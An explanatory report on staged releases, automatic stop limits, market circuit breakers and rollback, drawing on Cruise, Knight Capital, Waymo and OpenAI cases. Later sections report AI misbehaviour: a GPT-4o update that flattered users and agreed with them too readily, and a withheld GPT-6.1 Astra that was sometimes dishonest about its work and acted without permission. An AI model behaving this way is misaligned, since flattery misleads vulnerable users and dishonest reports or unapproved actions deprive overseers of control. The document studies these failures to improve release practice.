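Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), had hired the firm, which did not interview the regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw. Stanford CIS also pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

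The US Justice Department and the SEC had opened investigations by January 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 that year, and in September NHTSA fined it $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports. In November it agreed to a $500,000 fine and admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to explain as a series of innocent technical problems.

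GM stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. The crash probably contributed, since Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver. The fines totalled about $2.1 million, a tiny part of the cost.

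## Staged release, restriction and rollback

The day after the 2023 crash, Cruise's executives chose between leaving their whole fleet on the road and taking all of it off. Operators can often avoid such a choice by releasing new software gradually and keeping a quick way to restrict or remove it.

### Running a new version silently

The most cautious first step is to run the new version beside the old one on the same inputs, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The operator records the cases where the two versions disagree and has people check which was right. If they disagree on 0.1% of a million decisions, reviewers have 1,000 cases to check.

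Shadow mode is good at finding crashes, delays and common errors in real conditions, and it puts nobody at risk. It can't find a mistake that both versions make, because they then agree. It also shows little about what the new version's decisions would have led to. If the new software would have braked and the old software drove on, the recording shows only how other drivers reacted to a car that drove on. Salako and Muhammad describe research that simulates the missing events, including changes in how other road users respond, but the results are then only as good as the simulation. Testing a new trading program in shadow mode has the same problem, because orders it never sends can't move prices.

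### Releasing to a small share first

In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users or vehicles and widens the release if the results are good. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| The failure happens once in | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | In 100,000 uses | In 1 million uses |
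|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 uses | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 uses | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 million uses | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a failure occurs on average once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a first stage of 10,000 uses. If the service has 10 million uses a day, that failure will happen about 100 times a day after full release.

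Releasing a new version in small stages reduces the harm from rare failures. Suppose a failure would happen about 100 times a day if everyone had the new version, and the operator needs three days to notice it and stop the release. With 1% of the service on the new version, the failure will have happened about three times by then, instead of 300. However, collecting the same amount of evidence at 1% takes 100 times as long as it would at full release.

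The operator also learns more if it picks the first users at random, because it can compare them with people using the old version on the same days, when a holiday or a storm would affect both groups. Volunteers, for example, are less informative because they may use a system differently from the wider public, as in Google's trial of AI Overviews. But no small stage can show what happens when a whole fleet needs help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut.

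### Confidence bootstrapping

An operator has to decide how fast to widen a release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) proposed confidence bootstrapping, in which exposure grows only as fast as past safe operation justifies. The safety claim at each stage covers only the next period.

The idea of staged release has roots in aviation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) points out that an aircraft type might make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests can't support a claim about the whole lifetime, but regulators initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months and the few aircraft that will be flying then. Six months without a failure then support a claim about the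 next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification already works, though they proposed experiments to check whether the numbers support this.

The method starts from a single prior belief, the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. After some period of operation without an accident, the chance that a period *k* times as long will also have none is

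(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x),

where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses whichever value gives the lowest answer. The worst case is a system that is good enough to have lasted this long but bad enough to fail soon. If *P* is 80% and *k* is 3, the lowest answer is about 90%, when *x* is about 0.61.

The table gives Bishop and colleagues' calculations of how confident an assessor must be at the start to make a claim about the next period.

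| Next period, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed to claim 90% | Needed to claim 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 99% |

For a period 100 times as long as the record, the assessor has to be almost as confident before any driving as after it.

In one example, a developer tests driverless cars that each cover 10,000 km a month. Simulations and track tests have made the developer 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million km. The cars may still have faults, but a rate that low adds only about a 1% chance of an accident over the first 100 vehicle-months, so it is treated as zero. The developer wants 90% confidence that each period of operation will pass without an accident, which allows each period to be three times as long as all the operation before it.

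| Month | Cars | Total vehicle-months without an accident | Further vehicle-months this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, it will complete the 39 vehicle-months in 4.3 months. Most of the 90% comes from the developer's initial belief. With the flat prior that Littlewood and Strigini used, the chance of going three times as far without an accident would be only 25%.

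A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. Suppose five vehicles work for two years without an accident and *k* is 5. Their record supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about 10 months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the time the allowance will last never falls below about 15 months.

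The method assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same, that accidents on different trips are independent, and that the assessor has good evidence for the prior belief. Bishop and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic for machines such as driverless trucks in a mine. They are much less realistic for cars on public roads, whose developers would have to show that each update left the cars at least as safe as before. A single accident also removes all the confidence, and even an acceptably safe fleet of road cars will eventually have one. The method therefore suits only the early months of a road service.

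A talk abstract, *SCSC Talk* (2022), objects that this kind of bootstrapping, like phased release of updates, exposes road users to undue risk. It proposes basing each expansion on the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, instead of on accident-free driving. The objection has some force, because the developer in the example accepts up to a 10% chance of an accident in each period, and the other people on the road never agreed to that. But the two approaches are compatible, because the developer needs a good safety case to justify the initial 80%.

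### Automatic stop limits

An operator can also decide in advance how many failures will end a release, and have software stop it without a manager's approval. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 uses, the first stage has 10,000 uses, and the release stops at the fourth failure. A new version that fails at the same rate has a 2% chance of reaching that limit. The chance is only 14% for a version that fails twice as often, and 74% for one that fails five times as often. Stop limits are therefore better at catching large increases in the failure rate than small ones, and they catch only the kinds of failure that the operator counts.

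Automatic checks are most valuable in trading, where losses can build up faster than people can decide what to do. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. Brokers must also review these controls, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

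Knight's failure in 2012 shows why the limits have to cover the whole firm. The 4 million trades its router made averaged about 100 shares each, so a check on order size would have let most of them through. The SEC found that Knight's controls could not block orders that took the firm over its total capital limit, and that nobody had linked the account that received the shares to those controls. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $150 million a minute. If they had grown at a steady rate, an automatic limit of $300 million would have stopped the router after two minutes, and a proportionate loss would have been about $21 million instead of $460 million.

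The rule was already in force, but Knight had not followed it properly. In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule, and it doesn't show how many runaway programs the rule has stopped, because the press seldom reports blocked orders.

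### Circuit breakers and price bands

Exchanges apply stop limits to the whole market. US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except late in the day. At 20% it stops until the next day. After the Flash Crash, regulators also introduced price bands for single stocks. These block trades too far from a share's average price over the past five minutes, which for most large companies means more than 5% either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

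The five-second pause in futures trading during the Flash Crash came just before prices recovered, but pauses don't reverse a fall that has a lasting cause. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the 7% limit paused US trading on four days, and on two of them the S&P 500 still closed more than 9% down. Price bands can also add to confusion. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 securities, many of them exchange-traded funds, which are hard to price when trading in the shares they own has stopped.

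Some economists object that a halt can speed up selling beforehand, because investors rush to sell while they still can. This is called the magnet effect, and China's experience in January 2016 fits it well. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January shares fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening, and the fall reached 7% within a few minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the system after four days of trading. Investors were also reacting to bad economic news, so the episode doesn't prove that the limits caused the selling. But the two limits were so close together that the first pause was a warning that the market was about to shut. The wider gap between the first two US limits should make this less likely.

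### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, when the chatbot had 500 million users a week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

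The combined version did well in offline tests, and the small share of users who tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the model because users had responded well.

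Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a much more specific warning than the one it described in its post-mortem.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. A small trial can miss a 1-in-100,000 failure, but this flattery was common, and the trial users approved of it. OpenAI was using their approval as a proxy for answer quality, but flattery can raise approval while making answers worse.

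OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April, and complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

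OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The first of these commitments seems to have had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model gave up on tasks less readily than before, but wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

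### When rollback fails

Operators like rollbacks because the old version has a track record and the new one has just failed. But the old version's record may no longer apply, for the same reasons that any early record may stop applying.

A rollback can fail because the surrounding system has changed since the old version was last used. Knight's rollback made its losses worse because customers' orders now carried a flag that reactivated the old code. The data may also have changed. If a new version stores journey times in seconds and the old version reads them as minutes, a ten-minute trip will look like a ten-hour one after the rollback. An old model can also be out of date.

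A rollback also can't undo harm already done. Knight still owned billions of dollars of shares after its router stopped, and restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o didn't help people who had acted on the withdrawn version's flattery.

Finally, a rollback may restore a version with the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced its April update with a version from late March that was also too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it probably played a part in few of these cases, and they don't establish how far any version of the chatbot was to blame.

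The fault persists in newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more points in support of their initial view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

Operators can prepare for most problems with rolling back. They can keep the old version running for a small share of users, so that it stays exposed to current conditions, store data in a form that both versions can read, and rehearse the switch. If a failure leaves no time for checks and the system can stop safely, stopping it is usually better than switching to a version that nobody has tried recently. Knight, for example, could have stopped its system by disconnecting its router. Operators can also correct the new version, as Waymo did with its school bus hotfix. This keeps the release's other improvements but puts untried code into use.

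### Restriction and full withdrawal

Domain restriction works best when a fault appears only in conditions the operator can recognise in advance. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within a day of an incident, without waiting for engineers to find the cause.

A restriction also stops the operator from collecting evidence. Cars that stay off freeways add nothing to their freeway record, so the operator has to use simulations and supervised tests to decide when to return. It makes sense to treat the return as a new staged release and give only partial credit for driving elsewhere. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated this kind of partial credit for a change of season.

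Withdrawing a system completely prevents further failures, but people lose its benefits. Waymo's figures imply that there would be about 12 more injury crashes a week if average human drivers took over the four million miles its cars drive weekly. A regulator that suspended the whole service over its failures at closed freeway lanes could easily have caused more injuries than it prevented.

Users may also resist a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users told it. Many people complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that psychiatrists who compared the two models in October found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. The users who most wanted GPT-4o back were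 probably the most attached to it, and they may have had the most to gain from the change.
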